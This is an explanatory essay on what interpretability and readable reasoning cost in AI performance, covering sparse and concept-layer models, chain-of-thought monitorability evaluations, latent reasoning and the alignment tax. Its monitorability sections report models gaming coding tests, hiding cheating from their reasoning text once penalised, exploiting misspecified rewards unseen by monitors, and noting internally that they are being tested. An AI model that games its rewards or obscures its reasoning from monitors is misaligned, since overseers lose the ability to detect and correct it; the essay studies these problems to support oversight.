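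The ParityTransformer has a bottleneck in every layer, just before the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block of neurons that processes each token separately. The bottleneck rewrites the state as a weighted sum of a few features from a very large dictionary, and the MLP receives only that sum. These features have an advantage over those that researchers extract from a finished model, because the MLP can't use anything the features leave out.

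Storing such a dictionary for every layer in the conventional way would raise the larger model's parameter count from 1.3 billion to 4.5 billion and make training take about three times as long. Mack and colleagues avoid this by calculating each entry from its number, written in binary. Each of the entry's 2,048 coordinates depends on certain digits of that number and is positive if an even number of them are ones, or negative if odd. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary. A coordinate that uses the first and last digits is positive because both are ones, while one that uses the first two digits is negative because only one of them is. The digits are chosen so that any two entries are almost perpendicular and hardly interfere with each other. To find the right entries quickly, the model searches a hierarchy and scores only the "children" of features it has already selected.

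The compute multiplier has two parts. The ParityTransformer needs more training text to reach a given loss, and it takes longer over each token. Multiplying the two gives:

| Model | Loss (readable / ordinary) | Training tokens (readable / ordinary) | Time per token | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, two-level hierarchy | 2.808 / 2.828 | 20 billion / 3.0 billion | 1.22 times | 8 |
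| 205 million, two-level | 3.158 / 3.135 | 20 billion / 2.13 billion | 1.47 times | 14 |
| 205 million, three-level | 3.133 / 3.135 | 20 billion / 2.13 billion | 2.06 times | 19 |

Mack and colleagues estimate a factor of 8 to 14 "at the 1.3B parameter scale", but only the 8 follows from their model of that size. The 14 matches their smaller model. The factor may fall as models grow, but two sizes are too few to tell.

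The ordinary model in the first row is also a weak benchmark. It was trained on only 2.3 tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb for using computation efficiently is about 20. A smaller ordinary model trained on more text would probably have reached the same loss with less computation. The ParityTransformer, with 15 tokens per parameter, is much closer to the rule. Its multiplier is therefore probably higher than 8 when measured against the best ordinary model.

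The extra computation has mixed results. Mack and colleagues counted how many features they had to edit to flip a model's answer, for instance from one gendered pronoun to another. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than an ordinary model whose features they extracted after training. But its features did worse on a test of whether a short description of a feature predicts when it will be active.

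### Routing predictions through named concepts

The features of a ParityTransformer have no names until someone studies when they are active, whereas Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, starts with named features. Its developer, Guide Labs, is in the business of interpretable models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that readability sacrifices little performance.

Steerling-8B fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly one after another, an approach called diffusion. For each position, the network produces a list of numbers, h, from which an ordinary model would calculate the score of every possible token. Steerling-8B first passes h through a concept layer, which splits it into three parts:

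h = k + u + ε.

Here k is the contribution of more than 33,000 known, named concepts, and u is the contribution of about 100,000 further unknown concepts, which the model forms for itself and which have no names. ε is the remainder, which the concepts don't account for. Each token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits into the same three parts. With invented figures, "aspirin" might score 9.0, with 5.5 from known concepts (including 4.0 from "pain relief"), 2.5 from unknown concepts and 1.0 from the remainder. A user who wants less talk of painkillers can turn "pain relief" down.

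Madsen and colleagues used language models to compile and name the known concepts. In a blind test, people rated how well each name fitted the words most typical of its concept. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, then labelled the training text with these concepts. It processed about 1.5 trillion tokens, which took only roughly 2% as much computation as training Steerling-8B.

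### Does the concept layer have a fixed price?

To see whether the concept layer makes a model worse, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that it causes a small, fixed offset and that the cost of interpretability doesn't grow with scale. Their fitted curves have these exponents and floors, where the floor is the loss that a model would approach with unlimited size and data:

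| Type of model | Exponent without concepts | Exponent with concepts | Floor without | Floor with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.060 | 0.070 | 1.857 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 | 2.658 | 1.942 |

The offset they describe is in the exponents, and a fixed change in the exponent is not a fixed price. If the ordinary model's exponent is b and the readable model's is b′, the multiplier changes with the ordinary model's computation C in proportion to

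C^(b/b′ − 1).

Over a thousandfold increase in C, these exponents would shrink the multiplier by a factor of 2.7 for next-token models and 6.2 for diffusion models. With enough computation, the concept layer would start to improve the model.

That is probably an artefact, for a reason Madsen and colleagues give. Every model in the comparison, whatever its size, has the same concept library. The library takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This raises the smallest models' loss and makes the curve look steeper than it is. The floors look wrong for a similar reason. They are supposed to reflect how unpredictable text is, and adding a concept layer to a model can't lower that by 0.7. The fits are therefore poor evidence about whether the performance loss grows, shrinks or stays the same for large models.

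The most useful number, the multiplier, also can't be calculated from the exponents alone, because it depends on how high the two curves are as well as how steep. The floors limit the loss gap at equal computation, but too loosely to be of much use. If the floor for diffusion models without concepts is 2.658, no such model could have beaten Steerling-8B's loss of 2.72 by more than about 0.06. But the 90% interval for that floor reaches down to 1.95, which would allow a gap of up to 0.77.

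The small models also predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, 0.11 lower than it achieved. With an exponent of 0.072, closing that gap would take nearly 1.8 times the computation. A method with errors this large could easily miss a similar increase in computation caused by the concept layer. Training an otherwise identical model on the same text without that layer would be a much better test.

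Madsen and colleagues also compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times more computation. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of theirs. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give a compute multiplier, because the scores aren't equal and the models differ in training text and design. An ordinary model trained with half of Steerling-8B's computation might also have scored within 10% of those models, in which case the multiplier would be about 2.

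Some of the shortfall, however, has nothing to do with readability. Late in training, the developers masked so much of the text that the model had little context to work from, and its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell by about a quarter from its peak. They also found afterwards that they had included too little mathematics and code in the training data. A second attempt with the same concept layer might do better.

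### Why none of these is a readable policy

Zhang's sentence is the whole rule, whereas each of these language models makes only one part of its rule readable.

The readable part of a weight-sparse transformer is a circuit for a task that a researcher picked in advance. Gao and colleagues worked out three of these circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. At nine connections a day, a model with ten million nonzero weights would take one researcher about 3,000 years. Software could speed this up, but the result might still be far too long to take in. Each circuit is also only part of a larger network. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the explanation covers 9 of them. The circuit still works when the other parts are held at their average values, but Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully pass stricter tests,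 such as replacing those averages with values from other texts.

A ParityTransformer lets people see which features enter each MLP, but the MLP still processes them with ordinary dense weights. Attention, which moves information around the text, also uses dense weights. Mack and colleagues tried putting the bottleneck before attention as well, but found that this made the model less interpretable.

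Steerling-8B shows how much each concept contributed to a token, but not why the model treated the concept as relevant. An opaque network determines relevance, and it holds most of the parameters outside the concept layer, which are about 96% of the total. For the same reason, Zhang didn't count a sentence as readable if it relied on a neural network's prediction. Known and unknown concepts together also account for only 87.6% of the scores by the developers' measure, which doesn't show how much comes from concepts that have names.

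The developers could have raised that figure to 100% by deleting the remainder, ε. They tried this in a smaller model, but it lost too much ability, so they kept the remainder. This is some of the clearest evidence in the project that making a model readable reduces its ability, and that the loss grows as the explanation becomes more complete.

### Explaining a finished model instead

Most work on understanding language models is done after the model has been trained in the ordinary way. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features. The model itself runs unchanged, so its performance stays the same.

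The loss appears when the features replace the activity they describe. Bushnaq reports that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The features lacked what the model had learned from the rest of that computation. Studying how features in different layers interact requires several autoencoders at once, which could reduce performance further.

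These figures come from a comment written around 2024, and better autoencoders may lose less. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that the conversion into computation is difficult because the right scaling curve is hard to find. The comparison still shows that users of a sparse autoencoder keep the full model but get an incomplete explanation of it. A weight-sparse transformer is weaker for the compute it uses, but the explanation describes the network that is actually running.

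Gao and colleagues are trying to combine readability with efficiency by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. If this worked for larger models, a developer could use the ordinary model and read the sparse one. The sparse model would then be a post hoc explanation of the ordinary one, and could be wrong wherever the two differ.

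In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata questions whether readability needs special training. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, proposes as a working hypothesis that people can already understand most neurons in ordinary models, including very large ones. The essay's main example is an early image network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. When the design was later improved, with the same size and training data, nearly all the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The changes were meant to help the network learn, so in this case the same changes improved both performance and readability. But a network with billions of understandable neurons can still be too large for anyone to understand as a whole.

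Two leading research teams no longer treat a full explanation of how a model works as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these produce behaviour. It now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

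One newer tool is meant to produce descriptions that people can use, rather than exact mechanisms. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the method helped them find cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that a description is true.

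Another reason for Anthropic's change of direction, according to Lindsey, is that developers worry that more of a model's reasoning is moving to places where nobody can read it. Until now, they have been able to catch many problems by reading what a model writes while it reasons.

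## The price of keeping a model's reasoning in readable text

A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes as it works on a problem, before it answers or acts. Producing this text doesn't require the special architectures that readable models need. Keeping it informative can still reduce performance, because developers may have to avoid some kinds of training, run models less efficiently or reject designs that reason in numbers instead of words.

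### How a chain of thought differs from a readable policy

Suppose a shop asks a language model which customers should get a coupon. For the customer who bought a kettle, the model writes that she made a purchase last week and is unlikely to return soon, then decides not to mail her a coupon. The clerk can read this explanation to her, but it covers only her case. The model could decide differently for the next customer who bought a kettle, because the policy is still the opaque network.

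The text may also leave out what drove the decision. The network might have relied on her address without mentioning it. But a chain of thought has an advantage over a post hoc explanation. The model writes it before deciding, and each word feeds into the computation that follows, so the text can help produce the decision.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, rate reasoning text on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Catching misbehaviour may not require full coverage. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Any reader who knows that fact can still follow the text. They therefore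 aim for monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict a property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

### Two meanings of "monitorability tax"

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes using one language model to monitor another as it learned to write code at OpenAI. The model in training sometimes passed the tests without doing the task. A monitor that could read its chain of thought caught 95% of the cases involving two widespread exploits, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions and outputs.

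A developer might then want to penalise the model whenever its text reveals cheating. A little of this training made the model more capable without making it cheat more, but after a lot of it the model still cheated and its text no longer showed it. Because it is hard to tell when the text has stopped showing cheating, Baker and colleagues suggest that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on it. The improvement they forgo by doing so is the monitorability tax in this sense.

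OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses "tax" in a different sense, for the extra computation needed to run a small model for longer in place of a large one. A larger model does more computation for each word, so more of its reasoning can take place without appearing in the text. OpenAI trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of initial training computation and ran each with different amounts of written reasoning. A small model that wrote more could match the performance of a large model that wrote little, and its text was easier to monitor.

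The following figures are invented. The small model has a quarter of the large one's parameters, so it needs about a quarter of the computation per token. Monitorability is scored from 0 to 1.

| Model | Tokens written | Computation | Tasks solved | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | 1 | 60% | 0.55 |
| Small | 8,000 | 2 | 60% | 0.75 |
| Large | 2,000 | 2 | 64% | 0.62 |

Replacing the large model's short reasoning with the small model's long reasoning doubles the computation and leaves the success rate unchanged. With the same doubled computation, the large model would solve 64% of tasks, so choosing the small one gives up four percentage points. OpenAI calls both the extra computation and the lower success rate a monitorability tax. The first measures the trade-off at equal capability and the second at equal computation, like the two ways of comparing loss curves.

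OpenAI describes the loss of capability as small and the gain in monitorability as large. But it trained each model only once, and one of them differed noticeably from the rest. The capability tests were in mathematics, science and coding, the same fields as the training, so the trade-off could differ in other fields.

A developer would measure the first tax by comparing models trained with and without light pressure on the text, and the second by comparing models of different sizes, all trained without that pressure. A developer who both avoided the pressure and ran a smaller model would incur both taxes.

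### How OpenAI scores monitorability

OpenAI built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments between them. They are of three types:

- An intervention evaluation changes the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and tests whether the monitor can find out why the model's behaviour changed.
- A process evaluation uses problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and tests whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
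- An outcome-property evaluation uses outputs with a known property. If a coding task is impossible but the program passes the tests, the model must have got round them, and the monitor should be able to tell.

The basic score is

g-mean² = (share of cases with the property that the monitor flags) × (share of other cases that it leaves alone).

A monitor that flags 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

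Intervention evaluations need a correction because a model may give the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 50% of the time when a hint points to it and 10% of the time without the hint. The hint accounts for 80% of the wrong answers given with it, so a monitor that attributes 80% of them to the hint receives the full score for that part of the evaluation.

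Chance can distort this correction. Guan and colleagues run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, and originally kept every question on which the hint seemed to have an effect. Many of those effects were noise, so the monitor was being tested on influences that didn't exist. They now use 60% of the runs to choose the questions and the rest to calculate the score. Splitting the runs avoids Zhang's mistake of choosing the best opaque policy and measuring its lead on the same customers. With the new method, an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run turned out to be unreliable, because too few questions still showed a real effect.

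In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and outputs. But scores were very low on a test of whether the text reveals that a model is trying to please the user.

### Solutions that people can check

Before these evaluations, researchers had measured the price of a related requirement, that a model's written solutions be easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model to solve school mathematics problems while a much smaller model checked its work. Each round had two stages:

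1. The small model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model learned to write correct solutions that the small model accepted and, when told to play a "sneaky" role, incorrect ones that fooled it. Both kinds went into the small model's next round of training.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI also trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions became so hard to follow that people with 45 seconds to check each one made nearly twice as many errors. Training for checkable solutions kept them easy to judge but raised accuracy only half as much. Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) puts the final accuracy at 60% for the checkable solutions and 80% for those from the model trained only for correctness.

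Kirchner and colleagues thought this price might be too high, because the model had to use the same text to find the answer and to justify it. They suggested leaving the first text alone and training another model to rewrite it. Kim and Lee tried this with smaller models:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Trained for correct and checkable solutions | 22.3% |
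| Trained for correct answers, with a separate translator | 56.9% |

The translator almost eliminated the loss in performance, but it met a weaker requirement: its text must end in the original answer and pass the checker, but need not show how the first model reached that answer. That may be enough for a mathematics problem, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to know whether the model cheated. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that the model scoring 22.3% couldn't reason before writing its solution, which may explain much of its low accuracy.

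### What models gain by reasoning in vectors

At each step, an ordinary language model turns a vector, which is a long list of numbers, into a single token and discards most of what the vector contained. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes continuous thought models, which feed the vector back in as the next input and so can reason for several steps without producing text. If this made models much more capable, developers who insisted on readable text would give up a lot of performance.

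The gains so far are mixed. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters to reason in blends of several tokens, which added very little computation. On mathematics problems, they did as well as models trained on ordinary text when each had one attempt. They did better when one success in 32 attempts was enough, probably because their attempts varied more. The best results came from training with blends and then running the model with ordinary tokens, so a developer could get the benefit and still have text to read.

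*SofT-GRPO* (2025) reports that a similar method led at every number of attempts from 16 to 1,024. However, one of its two tests had only 30 problems, and on the other, every method eventually solved every problem.

Methods that replace all of the text with vectors have more trouble. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that two of them, Coconut and CODI, use fewer tokens but become unstable in training as the number of hidden steps grows. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that CODI can struggle when every step depends on the one before and there is no shortcut. A model trained on written steps can learn such tasks reliably.

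Even when vectors improve accuracy, the model may not be using them to reason. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026), Coconut was the most accurate method compared, but it scored 0.166 on a measure of how faithfully answers respond to edits, against 0.725 for written reasoning. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that changing Coconut's vectors hardly affected its answers. It also found that the model exploited biases in the data, so its accuracy might not carry over to problems without those biases.

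Researchers have also compared ordinary models at equal computation with a related design, the looped model, which passes its vectors through the same layers several times before writing each token. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) estimates from 116 trained models that running a block of layers r times is worth r^0.46 separate blocks. Four passes are therefore worth about 1.9 blocks but require the computation of four. A looped model with 410 million parameters did as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took about 1.7 times as much computation to train, as much as an ordinary model with a billion parameters.

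*Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) also ranks plain looped models behind ordinary ones at equal computation. On this evidence, avoiding looping does not make a model worse at predicting text. Reasoning may differ, since Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which looped models caught up with or overtook ordinary ones on reasoning tests. They also found that a better connection between loops raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.65, so looped models' disadvantage may shrink.

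Looping also doesn't have to replace written reasoning. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) combined one extra loop with a chain of thought and gained more than the sum of their separate gains. Developers would still have text to read, but more of the model's computation would happen outside that text.

### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind's released model DiffusionGemma does much of its computation between readable states. Like Steerling-8B, it uses diffusion. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, passing both the current tokens and a vector for each position from one revision to the next.

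*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) measures DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of calculations a model can perform without passing through something people can read. This depth is up to 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the ordinary model on which DiffusionGemma is based, if the states between revisions count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which typically reduces the higher figure to about a third of that maximum.

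To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues kept only the information in the vectors about tokens to which the model gave a probability above 3%. This made the intermediate states mostly readable without measurably lowering scores on mathematics, science and coding tests. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled words that ended up at or near the same position in the final text.

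The final text can still omit a step. In one example, the model had to continue a number sequence while writing "Gold" in place of certain 3s. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the next numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold", so someone who read only the finished answer would not see that 3. Despite this, DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same on OpenAI's monitorability evaluations.

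The experiment restricted a model that had already finished training and may have needed little of the information it lost. Engels and colleagues warn that the result depends on DiffusionGemma's design, which pulls its vectors towards those of words. A model with more freedom, or with much more training on the outcomes of its reasoning, might learn to use its vectors in ways that words can't capture. Restricting that model could then reduce its performance a lot.

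### Whether ordinary training keeps the text informative

Developers train reasoning models mainly by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers. If this training also made the text more informative, monitorability would come at no extra cost. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested this on two small models and found that it depends on the training data. The table shows the change in g-mean², averaged over both models:

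| Training data | Steps 0–300 | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably somewhat overstated, because they compare the starting score with the highest of several later ones. More capable models were not consistently easier to monitor. But when Xiong and colleagues added a final stage of instruction-following training, the best score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the other. A developer might therefore raise monitorability by choosing different training data.

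*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Yan and Hewitt (2026), is less encouraging. They trained three models with rewards that contradicted the instructions, for example by favouring answers that exceeded a stated word limit. The models learned to do what earned the reward, but their reasoning text still mostly discussed the instructions. The monitor flagged only 18% of the violations, and the average monitorability score was 0.13. Flagging half of all cases at random would have scored at least 0.25. The training put no direct pressure on the text, so avoiding such pressure is not enough to keep it informative.

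The two studies are compatible. Xiong and colleagues mostly tested whether the text reveals the influence of a hint in the prompt, and they link the gains partly to models paying more attention to the prompt. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, the prompt contained no sign of what the reward favoured, so a model that mainly discusses its prompt will do well on Xiong and colleagues' kind of test and badly on Yan and Hewitt's.

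Yan and Hewitt's remedy uses the same tendency. They have another language model look at sample outputs and their rewards and describe what the reward seems to favour, then add this description to the prompt during training. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, without anyone having to know in advance what was wrong with the reward.

Flawed rewards don't always have such a large effect. The coding model that Baker and colleagues monitored also exploited flaws in its tests, but its text revealed this 95% of the time, possibly because it had to work out how to get round the tests, whereas writing an overlong answer takes no planning. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models are easier to monitor on tasks that require several steps of reasoning. If that is the explanation, text will be most useful for catching misbehaviour that a model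 has to plan, and developers will need other ways to catch simple habits it learned from a flawed reward.

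## How far the measure transfers to safety requirements

Zhang could put the price of readability in cents because the coupon problem met six conditions:

- The policy had only two actions to choose from, mailing a coupon or not mailing one.
- The shop had an agreed objective that it could measure in money.
- A computer could search the readable policies for a good one.
- Zhang could fit several strong opaque policies and use the best as the benchmark.
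- The random mailing let Zhang estimate what each policy would earn without trying it on customers.
- The sentence was the whole rule.

A safety requirement for AI models could replace a model with a readable policy, constrain its architecture so that people can inspect its parts, or keep its reasoning in readable text. The six conditions hold to very different degrees:

| Condition | Readable policy instead of a model | Readable architecture | Readable reasoning |
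|---|---|---|---|
| Few actions | For narrow decisions | No | No |
| Objective in money | Partly, as severe harms are hard to price | No | No |
| Searchable readable class | Yes, for short rules | Barely, as each candidate needs a training run | Barely, for the same reason |
| Strong opaque benchmark | Yes | Yes, but expensive | Only if someone builds the less readable model |
| Unbiased test without deployment | Yes, with random assignment or a simulation | For text prediction, not for rare behaviour | For test tasks, not for rare behaviour |
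| Statement is the whole rule | Yes | No | No |

Replacing a model with a short rule comes closest to the coupon problem, but only for narrow decisions. A bank could replace a network that blocks suspicious payments with such a rule and compare how much money each saves. Nobody could write a one-sentence rule to replace a model that writes software, because the model has too many possible actions. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a 500-token answer is one of 50,000⁵⁰⁰ possible actions.

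Researchers who can't find the best readable policy will probably overstate how much performance readability gives up. Gao and colleagues report that their training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive, and they doubt that it explores the possible patterns of connections efficiently. A better method might therefore lower their compute multiplier.

The measure can also understate how much performance readable reasoning gives up compared with the best model a developer could build if nobody had to read its text. While no such model exists, readable reasoning can seem to give up nothing. That may be changing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that its chain of thought was much less monitorable than those of earlier models (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). Press reports suggest that it is a looped model,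 though OpenAI has not confirmed this. Training an ordinary model on the same data with the same amount of computation would show how much ability, if any, the design adds.

Without an agreed objective, nobody can weigh the sacrifice made for readability against its benefit. A shop can compare 23 cents per customer with a fine, but a developer can't compare eight times the computation with fewer accidents until someone values both. If the readable part isn't the whole rule, the developer also gets only part of what Zhang's sentence provides. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case no amount of computation would make them fully readable.

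### When an average hides the benefit

The cost of explanation is a difference between averages, but a readable policy's main safety benefit would be to prevent rare, severe losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company uses an AI agent, a model that acts on a computer by itself, to maintain its customers' databases. A separate policy decides which of the agent's commands may run. The readable version of that policy earns 7.5% less on ordinary tasks, but is less likely to let the agent destroy a database, which would cost $1 million:

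| | Opaque policy | Readable policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary profit per task | $100.00 | $92.50 |
| Chance of losing $1 million | 20 in a million | 5 in a million |
| Expected severe loss per task | $20.00 | $5.00 |
| Profit after severe losses | $80.00 | $87.50 |

Write p for each policy's chance of a severe loss and L for the size of that loss. The readable policy is better overall when

(p_opaque − p_readable) × L > cost of explanation on ordinary tasks.

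The readable policy is worth using if it lowers the probability of a severe loss by at least 7.5 in a million ($7.50 divided by $1 million), or about one loss prevented in every 133,000 tasks.

A trial of 10,000 tasks with each policy would probably not show this benefit. There is a 78% chance that no severe loss would occur under either policy, in which case the company would see only that readability lowers profit by 7.5%. The company would need roughly 450,000 tasks with each policy to tell the two loss rates apart. Removing extreme records, as Zhang did with the biggest spenders, would also hide the benefit, because it would remove every record of a lost database.

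This arithmetic does not show that the readable policy is safer. A short rule may miss a danger that a network would detect, and then it is worse in both performance and safety. Readability prevents a loss only if someone reads the rule, notices the dangerous clause and can change it. Fazelpour argues more broadly that a less accurate model can still lead to more accurate decisions, because the outcome also depends on how people and organisations use the model.

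### Converting computation into years

A compute multiplier is easier to judge when converted into a delay. Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, so a readable model could eventually match today's ordinary models without a larger budget.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. From three families of Llama models, they estimated that capability rises by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of training computation rises by one. At constant computation, the most capable models improved by 0.297 units a year, which gives a yearly efficiency gain of

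e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The delay for a readable model is then

years = log(multiplier) / log(yearly gain).

The ParityTransformer's multiplier of 8 to 14 corresponds to a delay of about 1.2 to 1.5 years, and the weight-sparse models' multiplier of 100 to 1,000 corresponds to about 2.6 to 3.9 years. These multipliers come from small models, so the delays apply to leading models only if the multipliers stay the same at much larger scale.

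The yearly gain is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold, depending mostly on which Llama family they use. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates of around three- to fourfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates a 16- to 60-fold gain for catching up with a level that other models have already reached. A readable model would have to catch up in this way, so the higher figures may be relevant.

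| Yearly gain | 8 times | 14 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.9 years | 2.4 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.2 years | 1.5 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 60-fold | 0.5 years | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

All these figures assume that readable models benefit fully from the yearly efficiency gains, which would keep them a constant distance behind ordinary models. If they get only half the gain on a logarithmic scale, their efficiency improves about 2.4-fold a year instead of sixfold. A readable model with a multiplier of 8 would then need 2.3 years to reach the level of today's ordinary models, and its multiplier would grow to almost 20 after one year.

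Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to doubt the assumption. They attribute 88% of the gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, and better balancing model size and training text. The transformer's advantage also grew with scale, from 7.9 times at one level of performance to 29 times at a better one. A readable model could probably adopt the better balance, but the next big gain might come from an architecture incompatible with its constraint. Smaller improvements may carry over more easily. For example, Mack and colleagues trained the ParityTransformer with Muon, a recent method for adjusting a network's weights that they also used for their ordinary models.

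Measuring the loss as a delay in training also leaves out the cost of running the model. Weight-sparse models take far more computation to run as well as to train, so their users would pay more for every answer.

### The alignment tax

AI researchers have a broader term for such costs. The alignment tax is the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, compared with leaving it unaligned. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates three kinds:

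- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model.
- A development tax is the extra money, computation and staff time that alignment requires.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a model that has finished its initial training into one that is sufficiently aligned.

The cost of explanation is a performance tax in this sense, and the work of finding the best sentence is a development tax. A readable architecture that needs eight times the computation to train adds to the development tax. The resulting delay doesn't quite fit Leike's third category, because it occurs during the initial training.

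Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra computation a model needs at the time of use to make up for its lost ability. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40%, but that counts the answer the model would have written anyway.)

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. The formula looks like Zhang's, but neither score is optimised. The difference measures the effect of one training procedure on one model, and a better procedure might lower the score less.

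The performance tax can be negative. Leike reports that people on average preferred InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to a GPT-3 model that lacked this training but was more than 100 times as large. Readable architectures have no comparable advantage for ordinary users, who would notice only that the model was slower or less capable.

### How competition changes what developers will pay

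Leike argues that even a 10% performance tax might be too high in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. On that view, no company could sell a general-purpose model that needs eight times the computation.

The limit is much higher for models that don't compete for customers. Leike's example is AI systems that do alignment research. Suppose their work would normally cost 1% as much as developing a new model. A multiplier of 8 to 14 would raise that to 8% to 14%, which a developer might accept. A multiplier of 100 would make the research cost as much as the new model, and one of 1,000 would make it cost ten times as much.

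For models that do compete, either the alignment tax has to fall or someone has to get developers to accept it. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* attributes this distinction to the researcher Paul Christiano. One way to get developers to accept the tax is to impose the same requirement on all of them, which would remove the advantage a company gains by refusing.

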